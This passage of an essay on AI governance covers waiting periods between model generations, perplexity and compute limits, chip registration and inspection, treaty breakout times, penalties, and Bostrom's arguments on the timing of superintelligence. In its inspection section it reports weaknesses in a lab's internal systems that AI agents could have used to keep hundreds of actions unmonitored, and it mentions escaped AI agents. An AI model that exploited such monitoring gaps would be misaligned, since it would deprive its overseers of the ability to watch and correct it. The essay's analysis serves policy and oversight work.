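With *T* at six months and no wait, ten generations take just under 12 months, and even a thousand would take no more than 12. With a 75-day wait (about 2.5 months) per generation, ten generations take about 37 months. With a 14-day wait, they take about 17. The wait makes little difference to the early generations, which are slow anyway, and matters most in a runaway process.

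This exaggerates the effect because it assumes that research stops during each wait, when in practice researchers would keep working with the previous model. Lifland allows for this and finds that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if applied to every generation of models, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts, but they suggest that a waiting period would slow AI progress more than delaying a single training run would.

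A waiting period is hard to enforce. Anthropic exempts safety work from the wait, but the same experiment may make a model both safer and more capable. Techtrenches.dev also objects that nobody outside the company is required to check which jobs used the new model.

### Finding a limit to agree on

Developers can't keep to a common limit unless they can all measure it. Governments have mostly used computing power, which they can count in operations. On November 22, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using perplexity instead, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model gave probability pᵢ to the token that actually came next at position *i*, then over *N* tokens its log-perplexity is

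L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

A lower score means better prediction, and e^(−L) is the probability that the model typically gave the right token. The figures below assume natural logarithms and use the scores from The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
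| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later OpenAI model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

Pachocki wants developers to agree not to pass a certain score until they have better ways to monitor what models are doing. Unlike a limit on computing power, this limit would still work if researchers found a way to train an equally good predictor with a tenth of the computing power, because the score measures how well the model predicts.

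But the table also shows why it is hard to choose a limit. A chatbot and a model that can solve open problems in mathematics are ten percentage points apart, and nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. OpenAI doesn't know what will appear at 0.69 either, so a limit there might be too strict or much too loose.

Developers also split text into tokens differently. If one developer splits the same text into 20 percent more tokens, the model's total uncertainty stays roughly the same but is spread over more tokens, so a score of 0.91 becomes about 0.76 without the model improving. Developers could mostly solve this by measuring uncertainty per character. They would also need to use the same test text, which someone would have to keep secret so that nobody trained a model on it.

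A more serious problem is that perplexity measures only pretraining. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026), OpenAI's scores barely differ between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which appeared almost three years later. Most of the company's progress in that time came from later stages of training, which taught models to reason at length before answering. A limit on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all of that progress. Pachocki admits this and wants to use other measurements too.

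In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, extended the proposal by calling for limits on how far AI can exceed human intelligence, to be raised as safety methods and people's abilities improve. They argue that a company that slows down on its own can't tell whether its rivals are doing the same. The hunters in a stag hunt have the same problem. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the plan has no starting limit, no named verifier and no penalty for a company that breaks it.

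Amodei proposes a law, because he doesn't think anyone should rely on self-regulation alone. As he explains in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, it would rest on five principles:

- Companies assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and the government can block training, internal use or release.
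- Independent evaluators work inside each company.
- Companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor.
- Models may pass set levels of capability only if safety and security have improved to match.

Lifland supports most of this but would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. A cap would be easier to apply because regulators can count chips, whereas companies will dispute any judgement about whether a model is safe enough. He thinks the science of risk assessment is too immature to settle such disputes. However, a cap would treat careful companies the same as careless ones.

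### Chips, data centres and inspectors

Inspectors can verify a limit on computing power because the most capable models need so many specialized chips. Only a few companies can make the best ones, mostly in Taiwan and with machines from a single Dutch firm, ASML, so governments could register each chip when it leaves the factory. A data centre with 100,000 advanced chips draws roughly 150 megawatts, as much as a small city, and its cooling equipment is visible in satellite images.

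In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers superhuman AI likely to kill everyone, published one of the most detailed draft treaties, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a leading chip from 2022, at a registered site. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the ban would apply to any new model trained with that much computation. People could keep using existing models.

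These numbers fit together. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second and in practice achieves perhaps 40 percent of that in training. A training run would then take about this long:

| Operations | 16 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 5 years | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^26 | 500 years | 10 months | 1 month |
| 10^27 | 5,000 years | 8 years | 10 months |

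Someone with 16 unregistered chips would therefore need five years to reach the limit, while a government with 100,000 hidden chips could reach it in about seven hours. If the world had 10 million such chips, the government would be hiding only 1 percent of them, so a register that was 99 percent complete would not be good enough.

Counting chips doesn't show what they are doing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in their memory. Developers would keep records of each training run, and inspectors would check that the records really produced those weights. Inspectors would need only a sample. If a secret run uses a share *f* of the chips and they examine *k* at random, they catch it with probability

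1 − (1 − f)^k

When *f* is 1 percent, 300 chips are enough for a 95 percent chance, however many chips there are in total. But this works only for chips that inspectors know about.

Newer training methods make training harder to detect. Developers now do much of their training by having a model attempt millions of problems and rewarding its successes. The chips spend most of this time generating answers, much as they do for paying customers, so the two activities are hard to tell apart by electricity use.

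Inspectors inside a company can learn much more, but even they have trouble verifying its claims. METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, reported in October that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the evaluators had not verified this. Confirming that a project doesn't exist will be much harder for foreign inspectors in a country that distrusts them than confirming a repair is for evaluators a company has invited.

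The White House accord of September 29 is a small step towards inspection. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia as signatories and describes the commitments as voluntary. At a meeting on December 3, the companies agreed to form internal monitoring teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by January 31, 2027. The auditors could become part of a verification system, but the accord sets no limit on AI capabilities for them to check.

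### Better algorithms and secret projects

A limit on computing power gets weaker as researchers learn to build equally capable models with less of it. Researchers at Epoch AI, including Besiroglu and Erdil, estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If a dangerous model needs 10^26 operations today and the limit is 10^24, researchers have to improve efficiency a hundredfold to build it legally. That takes about 6.6 halvings, or a little over four years at Epoch's central estimate and under three at the fast end.

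The treaty's members could lower the limit each year, but inspectors would then have to track smaller and smaller clusters. MIRI's researchers would therefore also ban research that makes training much more efficient. That ban would be the hardest part of the treaty to enforce, because ideas are easy to hide. It would still slow the research, since researchers test their ideas in large experiments. If AI systems begin to find these efficiency gains themselves, the limit could fail much sooner.

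A secret project doesn't have to defeat the treaty. What matters is whether others can find it and respond before it succeeds. Arms control experts call the time a country would need to build a weapon after breaking its commitments its breakout time. For AI the condition is

breakout time > time to detect + time to respond

If a dangerous model needs 10^27 operations and a cheater has 100,000 hidden chips, the table gives a breakout time of about ten months. Inspectors who usually find a violation within four months would leave governments six months to act. If better algorithms cut the requirement to 10^26, the breakout time falls to a month and the same inspectors would be too late. A strict limit that begins early therefore improves safety, because the cheater starts with a weaker model and has more left to do before reaching a dangerous one.

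### Penalties for whoever breaks the agreement

A company will keep to a limit for purely financial reasons only if

q × F > G

where *q* is the chance that somebody catches a violation, *F* is the penalty and *G* is what the company would gain. The European Union already has a version of this. Under its AI Act, developers must notify the European Commission of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, and assess and reduce its most serious risks. The Commission can fine them up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual revenue. For a company with revenue of $50 billion that is $1.5 billion, so with an even chance of getting caught, the fine would deter only violations worth less than $750 million. A lead in AI might be worth many times that.

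The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model in the EU, which is a stronger deterrent because it takes away what the company gained by cheating. But the Act does not limit how capable a model can be. It also applies to foreign developers only through what they offer in the EU, so a company that used a powerful model only for its own research elsewhere could avoid much of this pressure.

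Amodei's law would fill that gap in the United States by letting the government block internal use as well as release. Anthropic has lobbied for a more modest law. According to Techtrenches.dev, Politico reported in October on a draft bill that the company had been promoting in Congress. Under that bill, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Such a power would come too late to work as a speed limit, which has to restrain a company before anyone can prove that a disaster is near.

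Companies could instead agree among themselves to slow down. International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) reported in September that companies had discussed a joint safety body. American competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree to hold back their products, so they might need Congress to protect them. Critics also suspect that large companies want rules that only they can afford. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, accuses Amodei of letting established companies write the rules and shut out newcomers. His complaint applies more to audits and resident evaluators than to a cap on computing power, which would bind only companies that already have enormous data centres.

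Under MIRI's draft, members would respond to a violation with trade restrictions and other sanctions, and with sabotage or force only as a last resort. A government might well doubt that anyone would attack a data centre in China or the United States, since both countries have nuclear weapons. A threat by the other side to resume development too is more believable. As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, that threat works only if the cheater can't win before the other side responds.

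### A path for the United States and China

American companies can slow down alone only as long as they remain ahead. If their lead over China is six to twelve months, a six-week delay uses up between an eighth and a quarter of it. If they waited two to three months for each new model and made no progress in the meantime, while Chinese developers did not wait, the lead would be gone after two to six models. Amodei thinks export controls can protect the lead by limiting China's access to chips.

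Lifland doubts that this is enough. He thinks developers will need many years to learn how to build superhuman AI safely, longer than any American lead. He wants the United States to stop AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

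Under his plan, China could use the negotiations to catch up, and an American government that expected this would never begin them. A smaller first step would reduce the risk. For example, each country could invite the other's inspectors to one data centre, or both could stop building the largest new clusters for a few months and confirm the pause by satellite. Either step would reveal something about the other side's intentions without risking the whole American lead.

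In a deal to slow AI development, the United States could offer to relax its export controls on chips in return for inspections. But the controls also encourage China to build its own chip factories, whose output would be harder for Americans to count. A treaty that relied on registering chips would therefore be easier to verify now than after China has built a large chip industry.

The American and Chinese governments have only begun to cooperate on AI. After President Xi Jinping's visit in September, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and Axios reported that the countries had also agreed to a continuing dialogue on AI. The hotline could stop one side from mistaking an escaped AI agent for an attack. Officials could use the dialogue to discuss limits and inspections, but neither government has committed to any. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe a new public campaign,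 Team Human, that demands an international agreement to slow down, though it may influence American politicians more easily than Chinese ones.

### The price of waiting

Amodei calls a pause undesirable as well as infeasible, partly because he expects AI to cure diseases. This cost could be very large. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would one day prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would cost about 6 million lives. Set against the 8.2 billion people alive today, that equals a risk of extinction of

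6 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.07 percent

Among people now alive, a year's delay would prevent more deaths than it caused if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.07 percentage points. People who think the risk is several percent may find a reduction of that size plausible, but only if researchers use the year to make AI safer. Anyone who thinks the risk is below 0.07 percent should, by this calculation, oppose the delay.

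The proposals differ in how much they would delay. A rule could keep a new model out of AI research for 90 days while still letting hospitals use it. MIRI's treaty would hold back future models for years, so its supporters have to show that the danger is large and that a shorter delay would not be enough.

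## Who may steer technology, and who is responsible if no one does

A treaty that held back AI for years would bind billions of people, hardly any of whom would have helped write it. Anyone who wants to steer technology on that scale has to explain who may decide and why everyone else should accept the decision. Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, gives the most far-reaching reason for letting governments control what people do with technology, although he doesn't conclude that they should have that power.

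He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People have drawn many balls but no black one, which he attributes to luck, and they cannot put a ball back.

He illustrates a black ball by imagining a world in which anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. In that world, physicists could not have kept the method secret for long, and a few people would have used it. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, but nobody knew that until physicists had done the research.

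### The vulnerable world

The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. By devastation he means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

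- Police can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns.
- States have no reliable way to solve problems they share, especially when their security is at stake.
- People and states have many different motives, and a few people would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

A new technology could let individuals cause mass destruction, or give a powerful state an incentive to strike first. It could also give millions of people an incentive to do small things that add up to a disaster, as burning fuel would if the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide. Scientists could also cause a disaster by accident. In 1954 American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield 6 megatons and got 15, because they had misjudged how one form of lithium would react.

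Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. If it is true, ordinary policing will not be enough. He thinks that more than one person in a million might be willing to cause mass destruction whatever the punishment, and one in a million is about 8,200 people today. Suppose the number of attackers needed to devastate civilization is equally likely to fall between 1 and 10, 10 and 100, 100 and 1,000, or 1,000 and 10,000. The chance that 8,200 is enough is then about 98 percent. Halving the number of willing attackers lowers it only to 90 percent. If police stopped 99 in every 100, the chance that the remaining 82 were enough would still be 48 percent.

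He therefore describes a system in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI software analyzes the recordings, and officers step in when the software detects something suspicious. The system would cost about $140 a person each year, less than 1 percent of world output. Surveillance at home would not stop states from attacking each other, so a world with both kinds of danger would also need a global authority able to overrule states. The surveillance system and the global authority would each take years to build, while the warning might come only days before the disaster. He considers building the surveillance system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, and admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism".

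### Objections to giving anyone that much power

Bostrom lists many of the dangers himself. A despot could use the cameras to prevent a rebellion, and an intolerant majority could use them against people with unpopular beliefs. He suggests requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone can use the system. This safeguard would help, but it would have to keep working indefinitely. If the system had a 1 percent chance each year of falling into a tyrant's hands, the chance over fifty years would be about 40 percent, and people under complete surveillance might never get rid of him.

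A world authority could also make a mistake that nobody else was free to correct. When Portugal turned down Christopher Columbus, he took his proposal to Spain, but a world government's refusal would have been final. With many independent decision-makers, the danger is that one of them will approve something it shouldn't. If each of 20 governments has a 5 percent chance of wrongly approving a dangerous technology, the chance that at least one approves it is 64 percent. If all 20 had to agree, the dangerous technology would almost never be approved, but a good one that each government was 95 percent likely to approve would be approved only 36 percent of the time. Letting any government go ahead alone makes sense when others can undo a mistake, but requiring them all to agree makes more sense for something like a mirror bacterium, which nobody could recall.

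Established firms may capture the regulator. The US Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed airlines, let in no new major carriers between 1938 and 1978. Critics of Amodei's proposed AI law fear something similar. The danger is greatest when officials judge each application on its merits, because firms can then lobby over every application.

Friedrich Hayek's objection applies even to honest planners. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that no central body could collect the knowledge an economy depends on, because it is scattered among millions of people who each know their own circumstances. Prices let people use this knowledge without anyone collecting it. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers use less, though hardly any of them know the cause.

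This is a strong argument against a committee that picks the world's inventions, but a much weaker one against a ban on one dangerous design, because officials then need to know only about that danger. Prices also leave out harm to people outside the sale. Hayek accepted in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that a government could prohibit poisonous substances without damaging competition.

### Scientists, governments and international bodies

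Those who have held technologies back have mostly been scientists, elected governments or international bodies. The judgements in this table are rough.

| Who decides | Legitimacy | Competence | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists | Weak, since nobody elected them and many gain from the work | Best on how a technology works, no better than others on what is worth risking | Colleagues who need funding and a good name |
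| Elected governments | Strong at home, weak over foreigners and later generations | Good if they pay for independent advice | Everyone inside the country, and foreign firms that sell there |
| International bodies | Indirect, and some member governments are unelected | Good on narrow technical subjects, but slow | Worldwide on paper, though members have to do the enforcing |

The scientists who met at Asilomar in 1975 knew more about recombinant DNA than anyone else, but they left biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people off the agenda. The next year, Harvard's plan for a new laboratory alarmed the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts. The council stopped the riskier experiments for several months and appointed a board of residents, including a nun and a businessman, to study whether the research should go ahead. In early 1977 the board recommended allowing it with a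 few more safeguards than the federal rules required. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. Lay people can evidently judge a technical question if they have time and experts to consult. However, the council had no power over laboratories across the river in Boston.

International bodies have the opposite problem. In the UN General Assembly, Nauru's 12,000 people have the same vote as India's 1.4 billion, and any of five countries can veto a Security Council resolution. Bostrom points out that his argument doesn't strictly require a legitimate authority, because a dominant superpower could stabilize the world by imposing its rules on everyone in an emergency. This would solve the problem of reach, but most of the people under those rules would have had no vote.

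### Technology as legislation

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner compared innovations to legislative acts, because both can set the terms of public life for generations. If a highway or a power system settles how people live and who has power over whom, its designers are doing some of a legislature's work. In a democracy, binding rules need the consent of the people bound by them, so Winner argued that citizens should have a say in major technical choices and examine them as carefully as they would a bill.

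One of his examples is the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California developed from the late 1940s. Each machine cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could afford one. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s the industry had lost an estimated 32,000 jobs. The harvester had these effects without anyone plotting against small farmers. It needed only a research budget and buyers, while a law with the same effects would have gone through hearings and a vote.

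Winner's most famous example is weaker. He wrote that the planner Robert Moses built low bridges over the parkways of Long Island to keep out buses, and with them poor and Black visitors. The sociologist Bernward Joerges replied in 1999 that the parkways were already closed to buses, so the bridges may have made little difference. This doesn't refute Winner's general argument, because it is about how a design affects people, whatever the designer intended.

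It is harder to say which technologies need this consent. The United States grants more than 300,000 patents a year, and nobody could vote on them all. Buying a vacuum cleaner can count as consent because the neighbours are free to ignore it, but farm workers had to live with a harvester they did not buy. The case for a public decision is strongest when people can't opt out and the choice will be hard to reverse. As Collingridge pointed out, people often learn whether a technology meets these conditions only after it has spread.

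### "If we do not build it, someone else will"

If nobody with authority steers a technology, the people building it still decide whether to carry on. Many of them defend their work with an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. If we do not build this technology, someone else will.
2. They will build much the same thing at much the same time.
3. Our refusal would therefore make no difference.
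4. Nobody is to blame for a result that their refusal would not have changed.
5. We may therefore build it.

Whether someone else will build a technology depends on what it is. Someone else will very likely build AI systems that automate office work, since several rich companies are pursuing them. Someone else is much less likely to make mirror bacteria, since many of the scientists best placed to do so have decided not to.

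A replacement may also take longer. Barnett and colleagues write that the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to begin it, but hastening a technology still makes a difference because it changes when the technology arrives. Suppose 10,000 equally able people are working on it. Without one of them, a year's work takes about 53 minutes longer. If the employer hires a substitute who is nine-tenths as good, the delay is about five minutes. Roughly 170,000 people die every day, so if the technology could prevent all of those deaths, having it five minutes sooner would save about 600 lives. If it did harm on that scale, the same five minutes would be a reason not to join the work.

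Employers act as if their best researchers are hard to replace. Drago reports that Meta offered one AI researcher a billion dollars and that he accepted only after the company reportedly added another half billion.

Whoever builds a technology can also affect its form, because early designs tend to last. This may be a reason to join the race to build it. OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to Google, and some of OpenAI's staff later left to start Anthropic, which they meant to be more careful. Each company may well be safer than whoever would have taken its place. But they also added teams to the race, and in the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, extra teams usually increase the danger.

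A refusal can also change what other people do. Suppose that, of ten companies, one would stop work alone, a second would stop once one other had, a third once two had, and so on. If the first stops, all ten do, but if it decides that stopping is pointless, none does, although the other nine are just as willing in either case.

In 1939, the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues in several countries not to publish their work on nuclear chain reactions, so that German scientists would not learn from it. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway, and the others then saw little point in holding back. As Bostrom describes it, Szilard could hardly persuade people to keep quiet without explaining the danger, and explaining it spread the knowledge further.

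Refusing to develop a technology doesn't always lead others to refuse. A company that leaves a race improves its rivals' chances of winning, which may make them keener to continue. When the United States gave up its supersonic airliner, Britain and France continued with Concorde. Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in 1944, after learning that Germany was not building a bomb, and his departure did not noticeably slow the work. His refusal may have done more good after the war, when he helped to found the Pugwash conferences, where Soviet and Western scientists discussed arms control.

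The builder of a technology may be to blame even if refusing to build it would change nothing. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway, and if that were an excuse, nobody would be responsible for his death. Parfit concluded in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together do harm.

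Bernard Williams described a harder case in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist, can take a job developing chemical and biological weapons. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. A utilitarian, who judges acts only by their consequences, would probably tell George to accept. Williams thought this overlooked that George is responsible for his own actions in a way that he isn't for the other chemist's. There is also a practical problem, since taking the job helps only if George works more slowly than the enthusiast would, and an employer will not usually pay him to do that.

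### Technocalvinism

Drago calls the reasoning of Barnett and colleagues technocalvinism, which he defines as the idea that technological development is preordained, "leaving you blameless for your actions". The name comes from John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born who will be saved and who will be damned. He adds that Mechanize needs its recruits to believe technocalvinism. In his view, people who thought their cause inevitable would not have to work for it, yet Calvin preached constantly and Marx wrote a pamphlet to start a revolution.

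Someone can, without contradiction, believe that automation is coming and work to bring it sooner. Marx wrote in *Capital* that a society can't skip the stages of its development but can "shorten and lessen the birth-pangs". But as the blogger Keller argued, a person who speeds up automation is still responsible for leaving society less time to prepare, so a belief in inevitability excuses much less than it first seems to.

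Barnett and colleagues also argue that full automation is desirable, because it could bring cures that greatly extend billions of lives and perhaps an end to chronic pain. Their case therefore does not rest on being blameless. If they are right about these benefits, they have a good reason to hurry whether or not automation is inevitable, but inevitability alone gives them no reason to hurry.

### When believing in inevitability makes it true

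Believing that a technology is coming can help bring it about when each developer's choice depends on what it expects the others to do. In the stag hunt with the payoffs used earlier, a country holds back if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to hold back. If both countries put that chance at 70 percent, both hold back. If a persuasive forecaster lowers their estimates to 60 percent, both build, and the forecast appears to have been correct. Chipmakers who all planned for Moore's law were in a similar position, except that most people welcomed the result. But in a true prisoner's dilemma, the forecaster changes nothing, because each country would build regardless of what it expected its rival to do.

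The belief can also narrow what politicians ask for. Writing in Technology and Society, the historian G. Pascal Zachary discusses a 2025 video in which Senator Bernie Sanders warned that AI could destroy perhaps 100 million American jobs within ten years. Sanders proposed a 32-hour week with no loss of pay and higher taxes on the wealthy. These measures would help people live with AI, but they leave companies to decide what they build. Zachary thinks nearly every influential American who talks about AI treats it this way, as an outside force that people can only contain with "guardrails". He quotes an essay from about 25 years ago in which Winner made the same complaint about technology in general and criticized scholars for hardly noticing how widespread the belief was.

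### What a year of delay is worth

Someone who is able to delay a technology still has to decide whether to do it. Suppose the technology would bring one unit of benefit a year and the whole future is worth 1,000 units. A one-year delay costs one unit. If it reduces the chance of losing the future by Δ, it is worth 1,000 × Δ, so it pays when

Δ > 1 / 1,000 = 0.1 percentage points

The same test applies to each further year. If the first year of waiting cuts the risk by 2 percentage points and each later year cuts it by half as much as the year before, waiting is worthwhile for five years, since the fifth year still removes 0.125 points and the sixth only about 0.06. Waiting may also be dangerous. If the technology would end another risk, such as a 0.1 percent chance each year of a pandemic that kills everyone, the threshold for a delay roughly doubles.

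The threshold falls as the future becomes more valuable. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) argued that an advanced civilization could support an enormous number of happy people throughout the reachable universe, and that each year of delay therefore prevents a huge number of worthwhile lives. But he concluded that utilitarians should maximize safety rather than speed, because a catastrophe would prevent all of those lives. If such a future lasted a billion years, reducing the chance of losing it by one percentage point would be worth a delay of ten million years.

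### The people who would die waiting

Most of the value in that calculation belongs to people who do not exist yet. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers the question for only the people alive now. He likens the choice about advanced AI to a patient's decision whether to have risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

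His simplest model compares launching a superintelligent AI now with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a safe superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

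or when *x* is below 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent. The figure of 97 percent is a poor guide to what anyone should accept, since few people would take a 3 percent chance of a very long life in exchange for almost certain death. Bostrom allows for this in later versions, where extra years are worth less to someone who already has many.

He also considers waiting while researchers make AI safer. Let *m₀* be the yearly death rate before the launch, *m₁* the rate after it, and *r* the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk. His solution is equivalent to launching once the risk has fallen to

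(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

With his death rates of 1/40 and 1/1,400, and a risk that falls by 10 percent a year, that is about 19 percent. The best delays come out as follows:

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
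| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary, and very slow progress usually makes waiting pointless, because people die faster than the danger shrinks.

The model probably overstates the harm of waiting. Its constant death rate of 1/40 a year implies about 205 million deaths annually. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to only about 62 million a year, or 0.76 percent of the population, because many people alive today are young. With that rate and a risk falling by 10 percent a year, people should at first wait until the risk falls to about 6 percent instead of 19. That is still a far higher risk than most people would accept if they cared about later generations.

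Bostrom sums up his view as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", though he draws no policy from these models. He wants developers to reach the capability quickly, then pause for months or a few years before full use, because researchers learn most about safety when they can study the actual system. He is most comfortable with a pause in which the leading company uses its own lead to take precautions, because such a pause ends when a rival catches up. A government ban or a treaty could last longer, but it might push the work into military or secret projects, or never end. Leads in AI are now only a few months long, however, so the pause he favours could last only that long.

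In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for accelerating AI, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom says in the preface to the forum version that he had planned a second analysis, aimed at minimizing existential risk, but set it aside because of length. That analysis could well favour much longer delays, as his 2003 argument did.

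Even among people now alive, the best date depends on who is choosing. An 80-year-old has roughly a 5 percent chance of dying within a year. By the same formula, if the risk fell by 10 percent a year, an 80-year-old who cared only about living longer would launch at a risk of about 32 percent. A healthy 20-year-old would lose almost nothing by waiting another year. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, similarly found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept bigger gambles than would be rational for humanity as a whole. Concern for family would lead many old people to wait for their grandchildren's sake, though it might lead some young people to hurry to help their grandparents. The presidents of the United States and China, who could do more than anyone else to set the date, are 80 and 73.
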